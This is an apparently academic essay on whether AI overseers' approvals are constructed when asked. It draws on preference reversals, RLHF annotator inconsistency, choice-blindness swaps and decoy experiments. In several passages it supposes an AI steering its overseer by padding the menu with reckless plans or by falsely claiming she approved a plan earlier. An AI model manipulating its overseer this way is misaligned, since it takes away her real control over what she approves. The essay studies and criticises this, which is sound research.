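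### Choosing and pricing

The main evidence comes from preference reversals. In a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets, played with 25-cent chips. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When people chose between them, they split about evenly. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent asked more for the long shot, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet.

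The reversals seem to happen because people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, whereas people who choose pay more attention to the chance of winning. Two sceptical economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, listed thirteen criticisms of the original experiments and designed their own to address them, but the reversals persisted. A later experiment tested for cyclic preferences and found them in only 10 per cent of the reversals. In the other 90 per cent, people ordered the bets one way when choosing and another way when pricing.

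The gap can be very large. Given two road safety programmes, 67 per cent of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

An overseer could build her approval of a migration plan in the same way. If the AI asks her to choose between c and m, she looks for a reason she could defend to her colleagues, thinks of safety, and picks c. If it asks what each plan is worth in staff hours, she thinks about time saved and puts m higher. If a is also on the list, she may notice that m is a compromise between a and c, and count that as another reason to pick it. She reads the plans correctly each time, and she had no earlier ranking of them that could have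 been distorted.

Even if the overseer constructs her approval when asked, there may well be a fact about what she would choose from a given menu in a given frame, and Christiano's AI, Arthur, could predict it. But none of her preferences makes one frame the right one, so whoever picks the frame helps decide what she approves of. If chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, Arthur can predict only how likely she is to make each choice.

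The approval she constructs may also be short-lived. Simon (2008) reports experiments in which people's preferences changed while they made a decision, but the changes had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If an AI stores her approval of m and uses it later, it may be acting on a preference she no longer has.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to score outputs as the annotators would, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the annotators' responses do not express preferences. *Position* distinguishes four kinds of response and illustrates them with cases from PRISM, a dataset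 of people's ratings of AI replies. In each case, one annotator gave the same reply different scores out of 100 on different occasions.

| Kind of response | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: she has no preference but answers anyway | An ordinary reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: she puts one together on the spot | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
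| Measurement artefact: the task has failed | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, though perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. An annotator with a genuine preference should give roughly the same response when an item comes up again later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, and when two options appear in the opposite order. Her responses to different items that involve the same value should also be consistent with each other.

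The researchers ran the first of these tests on PRISM. In 683 cases, the same annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20 per cent) the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, reply and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These figures do not show how common each kind is among annotations in general, because they classified only conflicting scores. The classification also depends partly on the researchers' view of whether anyone could care about the content. They counted all 18 conflicts over greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that such a rating might express.

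The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. When two requests meant the same thing, 71 per cent of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

The researchers had to decide which requests meant the same thing, and some of their decisions are open to question. Another annotator gave ratings of 93 and 12 to two questions about how to reverse-engineer an app. The writer of the lower-rated question said he was studying penetration testing, which a rater could reasonably find reassuring. A defender of redescription would say that these were different requests.

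Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Leaving out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of the requests. The paper's abstract presents the 13-point difference as the effect of leaving them out, but the analysis reports it as the gap between the two halves. If both halves rated equally many requests, dropping the less consistent half would raise the mean by only about half as much.

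So averaging over many annotators will not remove the problem. But the consistent annotators may not be right. Someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. Also, because the scale stops at 100, severe raters have less room to contradict themselves, which may account for part of the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce better reward models.

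### Defending a choice one did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when somebody swaps their choices. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better reply in each. Immediately after four of these choices, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant had rejected a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet and chosen one explaining how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. When shown the rejected reply, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

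This is weaker evidence for construction than it looks. The participants could no longer see both replies, so some of them may have had a real preference and forgotten which text it was for. In 34.5 per cent of the swaps, the person did not report a swap but gave an explanation that drew on the reply they had originally chosen, so the original preference seems to have influenced about a third of the explanations. In another 21 per cent, the explanation drew on the substituted reply, and in 35.5 per cent it was too vague to trace to either.

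The swap took place after people had recorded their choice, so the result does not mean that 91 per cent of annotators' labels are wrong either. Wu studied the effect of wrong labels separately, by reversing some labels in a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and training reward models on it. The average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected replies halved when 16.3 per cent of the labels were reversed for a small model and 32.6 per cent for a larger one. But with 10 per cent reversed, the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked only that figure would probably notice nothing wrong.

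Reversing the labels on the closest 30 per cent of pairs nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing them on the clearest 30 per cent left most of it intact. If annotators construct their preferences mainly when two replies are about equally good, the unstable labels will be concentrated on the pairs where errors do the most harm.

Swaps can also create preferences. Wu cites experiments in which people were shown a face they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and then favored that face in later choices. In others, swapping people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. An AI might get its overseer to approve m now by telling her that she approved m last week, when she had actually approved c.

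Replacing the human overseer with a model does not reliably help. Wu had fifteen language models compare replies, then told each model that it had preferred the one it had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, but the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. Some models seem to have been checking their earlier reasoning. When Wu removed that reasoning from the conversation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. The models changed their judgments more often when Wu openly disagreed with them. They typically switched to the other reply about nine times in ten when told that it was much better and that they should reconsider.

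### Which findings concern the menu

None of these experiments was designed to change the menu. The gamblers chose between two bets and then priced the same two. The PluriHarms annotators saw the same request in different words, and the participants in the swapping study had only two replies to choose from throughout. PRISM may be a partial exception, because people scored replies from several models side by side. A greeting that scored 50 beside a warmer one might score 100 beside a rude one, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not check which other replies were on the screen.

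Their tests would not detect the overseer who always picks the middle plan. She gives the same answer a month later, however the question is worded and whatever order the plans are in, and she favours the more cautious plan in every pair. The researchers would conclude that she has genuine preferences, and would learn that her choices depend on the menu only if they added a plan to the list. In one sense their conclusion would be right, because her policy of taking the middle plan exists before anyone asks her, so menu dependence does not prove that approval is constructed when the overseer is asked.

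The view that approval is constructed would still explain much of menu dependence. Slovic draws on work by Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, who hold that people choose by finding reasons and that the context affects which reasons they find. An extra plan can supply a reason, as plan a does when it makes m a compromise. But we cannot infer how much an extra option would sway people from evidence that they answer differently when they price options and when they choose between them.

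### Judgements that stay the same

One objection is that many approvals are stable. The overseer will reject a plan that loses the company's records however the AI asks about it. Ghafouri and colleagues largely agree. They think people probably have stable preferences when comparing a clearly better output with a clearly worse one, and that problems arise mainly with contested values and unfamiliar questions. Slovic limits his claim similarly and reports two experiments in which preference reversals disappeared after people had traded repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency.

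Like Bernheim and Rangel's relation, though, this reply is more useful for prohibitions than for choices among good plans. A competent AI will seldom propose a plan that loses the records, so the overseer will mostly face close decisions, such as c against m. She may also get little of the feedback that steadied the traders, since a company rarely moves its records. Some of the least stable scores in PRISM were for responses that were easy to judge, such as a correct answer about geocaching that one annotator scored 89 and then 15. Carelessness could explain this, although Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistencies even among annotators who had passed attention checks.

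Slovic and two colleagues wrote that people who design surveys about what the public would pay to protect the environment should see themselves as architects who build a defensible expression of value, not as archaeologists who uncover one. If asking an overseer also helps to create the answer, an AI's designers could accept the same role and ask about c and m as carefully as they can. Other writers would give up preferences as the target.

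### Leaving the choice open

Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, proposed a standard for economic policy that does not require people's preferences to be coherent. *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, his reply to a critic, Christian Schubert, says that each person should have the opportunity, whenever he faces a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences he then wants to act on. It also says that a sovereign expresses her will and her subjects obey, rather than her reporting a preference to an observer who decides how much weight to give it.

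Christiano's Arthur is much more like the observer. An AI that followed Sugden would keep c, m and a open and carry out whichever plan the overseer asked for. If she chose c on Monday and m on Friday, the AI would have no inconsistency to resolve, because Sugden's responsible person regards her future preferences as her own, even if she does not yet know them.

However, an opportunity set is a menu, and somebody has to decide which of the countless possible plans to put on it. The criterion's only guidance is that more is better, so it doesn't rule out padding. When an AI adds two reckless plans to {c, m, a} so that the middle-choosing overseer switches from m to a, she has lost no opportunities and gained two. Schubert objects that long lists overwhelm people. Sugden replies that later research failed to replicate the well-known jam experiment, and that Amazon does well by offering an enormous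 range. But a list of five plans can steer an overseer without overwhelming her.

The criterion also gives no value to being able to restrict one's later choices. An overseer who worries that an AI will talk her into a might want to rule it out now, while she is thinking clearly. Sugden accepts that some people want such constraints and that his criterion may need amending for them, but he thinks these cases are exceptional. He designed the criterion for public policy, though, and such cases may be less exceptional for someone who supervises a persuasive AI. Finally, an AI that has to act at once cannot wait for the overseer to choose, whereas predictions like Arthur's would let it act without waiting.

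### Knowing what influences the choice

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev share Sugden's reluctance to judge other people's preferences, but they think people may object to some influences on their choices once they learn about them. In their example, a diner chooses a cake partly for its size, which he has noticed, and partly because it stands at the front of the buffet, without noticing its position. An influence is hidden if it affects a person's choice without her knowledge. One situation is better than another if it lacks at least one of the other's hidden influences and adds none.

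On this view, an AI that discovers the overseer picks m only when a is on the list should tell her so, and perhaps show her the plans with and without a before she decides. It should not use the discovery to steer her, even towards a plan it thinks is better for her. Once told, she may decide she likes compromises and keep choosing c from two plans and m from three. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would not object, because they are concerned with how she reaches her choice, not whether her choices are consistent.

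Of the proposals to replace preferences, this one deals most directly with the menu's effect on choice, but it needs a stricter definition of knowledge. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's formal definition counts a feature as known if the person can tell whether an option has it. The overseer can see that m is the middle plan, so by that definition nothing is hidden from her. But she may not know that m's position affects her choice, and the criterion helps her only if K requires her to know that.

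It does not let the overseer judge the plans without a menu either, because she has to see them on some list, just as the cake has to stand somewhere on the buffet. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev say that nobody could consider a choice from every possible angle. An AI would therefore have to select a few lists to show her, and its selection could influence her as much as a single list would. The criterion gives little guidance on the selection, because it cannot compare two situations when each has a hidden influence that the other lacks. For example, if the AI has time to tell her about the effect of a's presence or of the plans' order, but not both, the criterion does not determine which to choose.

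### The norms of an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that people construct preferences, but add that people construct them from their values. The overseer judges each plan by several values, such as safety and speed, and makes a trade-off between them that depends on the context. The values may be stable even if the trade-off is not. So an AI can learn that she cares about safety and speed even though she has no settled view of c and m.

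They think that an AI with a narrow task can still learn people's preferences as a single score if people are willing to trade off the values involved, as they usually are when buying groceries. A general-purpose assistant should instead follow the norms of its role. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants, does not pretend to know the right answer to a hard choice, and helps her make that choice without manipulating her. With plans c and m available, it would explain what each puts at risk and leave the decision to the overseer. It would not add reckless plans to make plan a look moderate, although Sugden's criterion would allow that.

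This seems to me the best answer to the worry about steering, because we can call the manipulation wrong without first settling which plan she really prefers. But menu dependence becomes a problem again when the AI has to learn the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants on human judgements of what good assistance is. They point out that annotators already give such judgements, since developers typically ask them which reply is more helpful or harmless rather than which they would like for themselves. An annotator who compares a frank warning with a curt refusal may call the warning helpful, then change her mind when she sees a reply that gives the same warning and also offers to run a test migration.

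Written principles are less vulnerable to this, because people can debate a rule such as "do not pad the list" once, at length, without comparing particular replies. But a norm can itself refer to the menu. "Recommend the safest plan that meets the deadline" picks out different plans from different lists, as does the overseer's own norm against the bolder half. Even an assistant that has learned such a norm perfectly has to know which plans count as available.

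## How much choices shift with the menu, and whether people call the shifts mistakes

The middle-choosing overseer switches from c to m whenever a is on the list. Real overseers probably wouldn't switch every time. If an extra plan changed their choice one time in a hundred, an AI with a single ranking would rarely go wrong, and it would matter little which of the five views its designers held. The designers would have to choose among those views if the rate were one in three. Marketing researchers and psychologists have measured such shifts since the early 1980s, and some economists have asked people whether they stand by their inconsistent choices.

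### Three ways a third option can change a choice

Most experiments start with two options, each better than the other in one respect. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two apartments scored out of ten, one more spacious and the other better located, and added a decoy. The last two rows of the table follow the same pattern.

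| Apartment | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Spacious | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Central | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Decoy | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Extreme | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Near-copy | 7.5 | 5.6 |

Suppose people split evenly between the spacious and central apartments when they see only those two. The decoy is smaller and worse located than the spacious apartment, though larger than the central one. Almost nobody wants the decoy, but adding it might raise the spacious apartment's share to 60 per cent. Researchers call this the attraction effect.

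The compromise effect favours options in the middle. The extreme apartment is even larger and further out than the spacious one, so the spacious one looks moderate beside it. If 10 per cent of people take the extreme apartment, 50 per cent the spacious one and 40 per cent the central one, the spacious apartment has gained from being in the middle. The middle-choosing overseer always shows this effect.

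In the similarity effect, a new option takes choices away from the one it resembles. When the near-copy is available, people who want space may split equally between the two almost identical apartments, so that each gets 25 per cent of the choices and the central apartment gets 50 per cent.

All these examples violate IIA, because the odds between the spacious and central apartments start out even and end up uneven. But a group's odds can shift without anyone in it having menu-dependent preferences. In the similarity example, half the people could always put space first and the other half could always put location first.

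Regularity is a better test of whether individuals' choices depend on the menu. It requires that adding an option never raises the share of people choosing an option already there. Suppose everyone in a group has a fixed ranking without ties. Anyone who takes the spacious apartment from a long list ranks it above everything else on the list, so she would also take it from a shorter list that still included it. Its share therefore can't grow as options are added. For a single person who always gives the same answer to the same menu, regularity is the same as contraction consistency. The attraction example violates regularity because the spacious apartment's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent when the decoy is added. The decoy must therefore have changed the choices of at least a tenth of the group.

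### Decoys in the laboratory and the supermarket

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, reported violations of regularity of this kind. Researchers had usually assumed that a new product takes most of its sales from the products it resembles, but they found that adding an inferior product could make people more likely to choose the better one it resembled. Others have since reported this attraction effect in people judging the areas of rectangles and in hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds, which presumably have no norms about menus.

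In 2014, two teams argued that the attraction effect depends on artificial descriptions. As Hasan and colleagues recount, Frederick, Lee and Baskin found no effect when people chose between pictures of apples and oranges, with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. Yang and Lynn also found no effect with images and verbal descriptions, for example when people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite with a lesser-known cola as the decoy. A later study found no effect when people chose films by their titles.

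One suggested explanation is that numbers make it clearer that the decoy is worse. This is incomplete, because a mouldy apple is also obviously worse than a fresh one. Perhaps people dismiss the mouldy apple without comparing it with anything. An overseer is more likely to compare options, because an AI will often present its plans as a table of costs, hours and failure rates, which is much more like the laboratory tasks than a bowl of fruit is.

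Hasan and colleagues studied when the attraction effect appears. A journal accepted their design before they collected the data, which makes the study a registered report. Nearly 2,000 people each made twelve choices among three versions of a product, such as a laptop or a roll of paper towels. The experimenters varied the order of the options, the table's layout, and whether people saw numbers or bar charts. They found a clear attraction effect in 23 of the 24 combinations, and the result in the other was in the same direction.

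On average, people picked the target, the option that the decoy resembled, 1.5 times as often as its competitor, or in 60 per cent of the choices between the two. Either option could be the target, depending on which of two decoys appeared, so an option's share was about 60 per cent with its own decoy and about 40 per cent with the other option's decoy. If people had fixed rankings, the two shares would have been equal, because nobody who ranks an option above its decoy would pick the decoy. The gap of 20 percentage points means that at least a fifth of the choices must have depended on which decoy was there.

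The order of the options also mattered. The target won 66 per cent of the time when the decoy came first and the target second, but only 56 per cent when the target came first and the decoy last. The effect was somewhat stronger with numbers (62 per cent) than with bar charts (58 per cent).

These figures probably overstate the effect for products in general. Hasan and colleagues took two of their products, paper towels and highlighters, from an earlier experiment in which participants chose the target at least 80 per cent of the time. In their own experiment, participants chose the target about 64 per cent of the time for those two products and 58 per cent for the three products with new numbers. Participants also earned 50 cents whatever they chose, so they had little reason to think hard.

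Cai and Pleskac, in *Where are the context effects?*, pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations and found that the attraction, compromise and similarity effects all reliably changed the original options' shares relative to each other. But the attraction and compromise effects only weakly changed an option's absolute share, which is what matters for regularity. An older meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found violations of IIA throughout, but violations of regularity only when the decoy favoured the higher-quality brand. Cai and Pleskac add that nearly all studies have arranged the options in one way, so the size of the effects on other menus is largely unknown.

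The effect seems much smaller outside the laboratory. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. They inferred which wines each customer could choose from using what other people bought in the same shop on the same day. They then took 20 pairs of popular wines that sold about equally well, one cheaper and the other rated higher by drinkers, and checked whether their sales depended on which other wines were in the shop.

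When the cheaper wine in a pair beat the average of the other wines on both price and rating, it took sales from the better-rated wine. The better-rated wine gained sales similarly when it beat the average instead. Devine and colleagues put the shift at roughly 1 per cent, but their regression implies about 2 percentage points towards the cheaper wine and 1 towards the better-rated one. The effect was stronger when a wine beat a larger share of the others, and it nearly disappeared among customers who bought wine often.

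The true effect of a decoy in a shop could be larger or smaller than this. A wine so bad that nobody buys it would be the purest decoy, but it would not appear in the sales records. Shops also don't stock their shelves at random, so some of the difference may come from who shops where. And many customers probably go straight to their usual bottle. An overseer who has to read every plan on a short list can't do that, although the result for frequent buyers suggests that experience would make her harder to sway.

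All these studies concern close decisions. Hasan and colleagues gave their new products' two main options similar total scores, and Devine and colleagues selected wines that sold about equally well. Suppose a decoy multiplies the odds in favour of its target by 1.5, whatever they were before. An option that people choose half the time would rise to 60 per cent, but one they choose 95 per cent of the time would rise only to about 97 per cent. If the decoy favoured its rival instead, that second option would fall to about 93 per cent. These experiments did not test whether the multiplier stays constant, but if it does, an AI can mostly ignore decoys when one plan is clearly better, though not when c and m are nearly tied.

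### Physicians with a second drug to consider

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives*, tested experts judging a case in their own field, rather than students or wine buyers. They sent family physicians in Ontario a description of a patient with osteoarthritis who was about to see a surgeon. Some physicians decided whether to start the patient on a particular drug in the meantime. Others had the same case but could choose one of two drugs or neither.

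The share of physicians who prescribed nothing was 19 percentage points higher when there were two drugs than when there was one, even though a second drug should make it more likely that a physician finds one worth trying. This violates regularity. Redelmeier and Shafir assigned the versions at random, so about a fifth of the physicians, or more, would have decided differently with the other version. They suggest that some physicians found it hard to choose between the drugs and prescribed neither to avoid the choice. They found similar shifts when neurologists and neurosurgeons decided which patient should have an operation first.

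An overseer might do the same with migration plans. She approves c when the only alternative is to leave the records where they are. If the AI offers both c and m, she can't decide between them and tells it to wait. An AI that had learned from single proposals that she approves c would then go ahead with c when she wanted it to wait.

Each physician answered a survey about an imaginary patient and saw only one version. So the experiment shows that expertise does not remove menu effects, but not whether any physician would have been embarrassed to choose differently in the two versions. Some might have defended the difference, for example by saying that when two drugs are about equally suitable, the surgeon is better placed to pick one. Testing this would require showing the same physician both of her decisions.

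### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023), in *Fast then slow*, let people revise their choices among options that included a decoy, without mentioning any rule about consistency. The attraction effect declined as people revised. This fits the idea that some decoy effects result from haste, as did the approval of the overseer who never read about m. But people can revise a choice without calling the earlier one a mistake.

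Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked more directly whether people see such shifts as mistakes. In their experiment, 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first decided which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Each rule appeared as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for lotteries with prizes of up to $30. One rule was that if you pick a lottery from a set of three, you also pick it when one of the other two is removed. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this rule IIA, but it is contraction consistency, because it concerns single choices and not odds.

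Subjects could adopt the rule and let it choose for them, or keep the choice for themselves. If this decision was selected for payment, the subject picked one of three lotteries. If she had adopted the rule, she received that lottery. Otherwise, she chose again between it and one of the others. The contraction rule was adopted by 83 per cent of subjects. Only 12 per cent adopted its opposite, under which the subject rejects from the pair whatever she picked from the three. So most subjects weren't simply agreeing to every rule or trying to avoid an extra decision.

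Participants then chose among actual lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people in earlier studies had broken the rules when choosing among them. Of those who had adopted the contraction rule, 38 per cent broke it at least once in four tests. Across all six rules in the experiment, people who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not.

In the last stage, subjects saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted. Nielsen and Rehbeck give an example with three lotteries:

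| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | $10 |
| Grey | 40% | $6 |
| White | 20% | $7 |

White is a decoy for black, because it offers the same chance of a smaller prize. A subject who picks black from all three but grey when offered only black and grey has broken the contraction rule. She could change either choice, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Subjects' choices conflicted with the contraction rule in 63 cases. In 78 per cent of these the subject changed her lottery choices to fit the rule, in 2 per cent she gave up the rule, and in 19 per cent she left the conflict alone. When people broke the opposite rule, they gave it up in 43 per cent of cases and changed their lottery choices to fit it in only 14 per cent.

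This is good evidence that most of these subjects did not want to defend a shift caused by a decoy lottery. It supports the view that menu effects are errors, at least for choices of this kind. It is less useful for recovering the preference behind the error, because a subject can become consistent by choosing black both times or grey both times.

She may also be using the rule to settle a choice she found difficult. In a related online experiment on a different rule, one participant said the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and reported switching all of them to what the rule would pick. Slovic would expect this of someone who had no settled preference and was glad of a reason to pick either option.

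Some of the violations may have had nothing to do with the third lottery. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested whether people who chose one lottery over another would make the same choice again. Of those who wanted to be consistent in this way, 46 per cent failed at least once, a higher share than broke the contraction rule. The lotteries were different, so the rates are not strictly comparable. But people who waver this much between two lotteries will sometimes break the contraction rule by accident, and they have no reason to defend a choice they made almost at random.

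### A larger test of the same rule

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. People were clearly more inclined to repair violations of the sensible rule than violations of its opposite in only two cases, the contraction rule and transitivity. Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on the contraction rule with 451 Americans, having registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They changed some of the lotteries because the original experiment had compared one choice from a pair with several choices from sets of three. A single answer could therefore produce several conflicts, and it was unclear which answer a subject should revise.

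The repair rates in the table are averages over people, so the original figure differs slightly from the 78 per cent of conflicts above.

| | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Bayle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110, in a laboratory | 451, online |
| Adopted the contraction rule | 83% | 78% |
| Adopted the opposite rule | 12% | 51% |
| Repaired conflicts with the contraction rule by changing lotteries | 71% | 21% |
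| Repaired conflicts with the opposite rule by changing lotteries | 17% | 7% |

People again preferred the contraction rule to its opposite and were again more willing to change their lotteries to fit it. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people regard violations of the rule as mistakes. But the typical participant did not correct most of her violations. The other 79 per cent includes both people who gave up the rule and people who left the conflict alone, which are very different reactions.

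The answers about the opposite rule are another reason for caution, because 78 per cent of participants adopted one rule and 51 per cent the other. At least 29 per cent must therefore have adopted both, although the two rules always pick different lotteries. Many participants probably did not understand the diagrams or were not paying attention. The replication confirms that the contraction rule has some appeal for people choosing lotteries, but an AI's designers could not use that result to justify overruling an overseer whenever her choices break the rule.

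### People who keep their violations

Other experiments, which tested different rules, have found that most people stand by their violations. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design because they suspected that it favoured the rules. They dropped the opposite rules, whose presence might have made the sensible ones look better than they were. They also let every subject revise, including those who had not adopted a rule or had not broken it, and presented lotteries in a way that could reveal a reason for breaking a rule.

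In one pair, the outcome depends on a random draw from four possible events.

| Chance of the event | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30, but lottery 1 gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and lottery 2 only 38 per cent. One of the rules therefore requires lottery 1. But if the last event occurs, someone who took lottery 1 will win nothing and know that she could have had €30. She may prefer lottery 2 to avoid that regret. Her reason depends on the menu, since she can only regret missing a prize that was on offer.

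Herweg and colleagues called a violation of a rule a mistake if the subject ended up endorsing the rule and changed her choices to fit it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 per cent of the violations that clearly fit either definition were intentional. For transitivity, which forbids cycles of preference, the figure was 73 per cent.

Part of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from which subjects each study counted. When Herweg and colleagues left out everyone who had not adopted the rule at the start, the intentional share for transitivity fell to 43 per cent. Including these people is defensible, because someone who rejects a rule and then breaks it is the clearest example of a person who doesn't accept it. But the intentional share then also includes subjects who never adopted the rule, broke it, and clicked through the last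 stage without changing anything. In about 70 per cent of the intentional cases, the subject's decision about the rule had not changed since the start, so it is hard to tell conviction from inertia.

Regret does not seem to explain the result either. Herweg and colleagues ran another version with 112 people, in which each lottery was a plain list of prizes and chances that did not show which prizes would coincide. The share of violations that were intentional was much the same, at 83 per cent for transitivity. If people had kept their violations because they could see what they might regret, hiding this should have made them less willing to keep them.

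Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, tested the principle that outcomes two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them. This principle had led Leonard Savage to reverse one of his own choices. Bayle and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse gave Savage's arguments for the principle to people who had violated it, and the violations persisted. Humphrey and Kruse got the same result in a second study in 2025. Slovic and Amos Tversky had also found this in 1974, but with only 29 subjects and imaginary gambles.

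Neither Herweg and colleagues nor Humphrey and Kruse tested a rule about adding an option to a menu, so their results do not contradict those on the contraction rule. They do undermine the assumption that people will drop an inconsistency once somebody explains it to them. An AI's designers could not assume, for example, that an overseer who breaks a consistency rule would welcome the AI's correction.

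### What lotteries leave out

Someone who picks black when white is available can offer little justification for her choice. She learns nothing about black from white's presence, since black's prize and probability are already on the screen. She takes nothing from anyone by choosing black, and no custom governs the choice. Lotteries and consumer products suit experimenters because they exclude most of Sen's reasons for letting a choice depend on the menu, but the experiments therefore provide little evidence about overseers who have such reasons.

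Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects knew that the coloured circles stood for lotteries, so the 83 per cent who agreed to the contraction rule were agreeing to it for gambles of up to $30, not for manners, fairness between departments, or trust in an AI. The dinner guest could accept the rule for lotteries and still leave the last apple. An overseer who would gladly undo the effect of a decoy might still insist on waiting when a migration would take the last free weekend.

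The compromise effect falls between these cases. A shopper who picks the middle of three cameras may be swayed by its position alone, but she may also be treating the range as information or choosing a balance on principle. Researchers who have only sales figures showing a compromise effect can't tell how many of the buyers would defend their choice.

### Testing overseers on an AI's plans

None of these experiments asked people to judge the plans of an AI they were responsible for. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method would adapt well to this. The subjects should be people who already approve the work of AI systems, such as engineers who review database migrations. They would first decide whether to adopt the contraction rule for plans. If they did, the AI could use a test system to carry out whatever plan the rule picked, without asking them again. The experimenters would also offer more specific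 policies, such as taking the middle plan, because someone who rejects the contraction rule may have another rule in mind.

Each engineer would then judge pairs of plans. After some unrelated work, she would judge the same pairs with a third plan added to each. The third plans would differ in the kind of reason they might give her to change her choice.

| Original pair | Added plan | What the addition could change |
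|---|---|---|
| c and m | A slower and riskier version of m | Nothing except how m compares |
| c and m | a | m becomes the middle plan, and may seem more feasible |
| Doing the work by hand, or m | m with the audit logs switched off | Her trust in the AI |
| Waiting, or m on the only free weekend | m on a second free weekend | Whether m uses up the last weekend |

The overseer should also see some pairs of plans twice, with no third plan added. If she changes her mind about one in ten of these repeated pairs, then a switch in one case out of ten after a third plan is added is no evidence of menu dependence. This control matters for engineers because many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects failed to choose the same lottery twice.

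In the final stage, she would see her conflicting choices side by side, whether or not she had adopted the rule. She would have to change her choice from the pair, change her choice from the longer list, or keep both and explain why, so that clicking through the screen would not be counted as a considered answer. Herweg and colleagues' results also suggest asking about all the conflicts of one kind together, since a person who sees that she made the same switch five times may recognise it as a policy rather than suspect a mistake.

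Sen's defenders would expect an engineer to call her switch a mistake in the first row and stand by it in the last. If she called her switches mistakes in every row, and always settled on the same plan, that would support the view that menu effects hide a stable preference. The second row is harder to predict. An engineer who keeps choosing c from the pair and m from the three should be able to give a reason. To check whether she had treated the list as information, the experimenters could tell her that a was listed only in error. Going back to c would suggest that she had, but someone who believes in compromise for its own sake might also go back to c if she thinks a plan listed in error does not count as one of the extremes.

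The experimenters should also vary which of the two choices appears first on the screen, and ask the engineers again a month later. If engineers tended to keep whichever choice they saw first, or changed their answer a month later, they would probably be constructing a preference during the revision. Their wish to be consistent would then not be evidence of which plan they had preferred all along.

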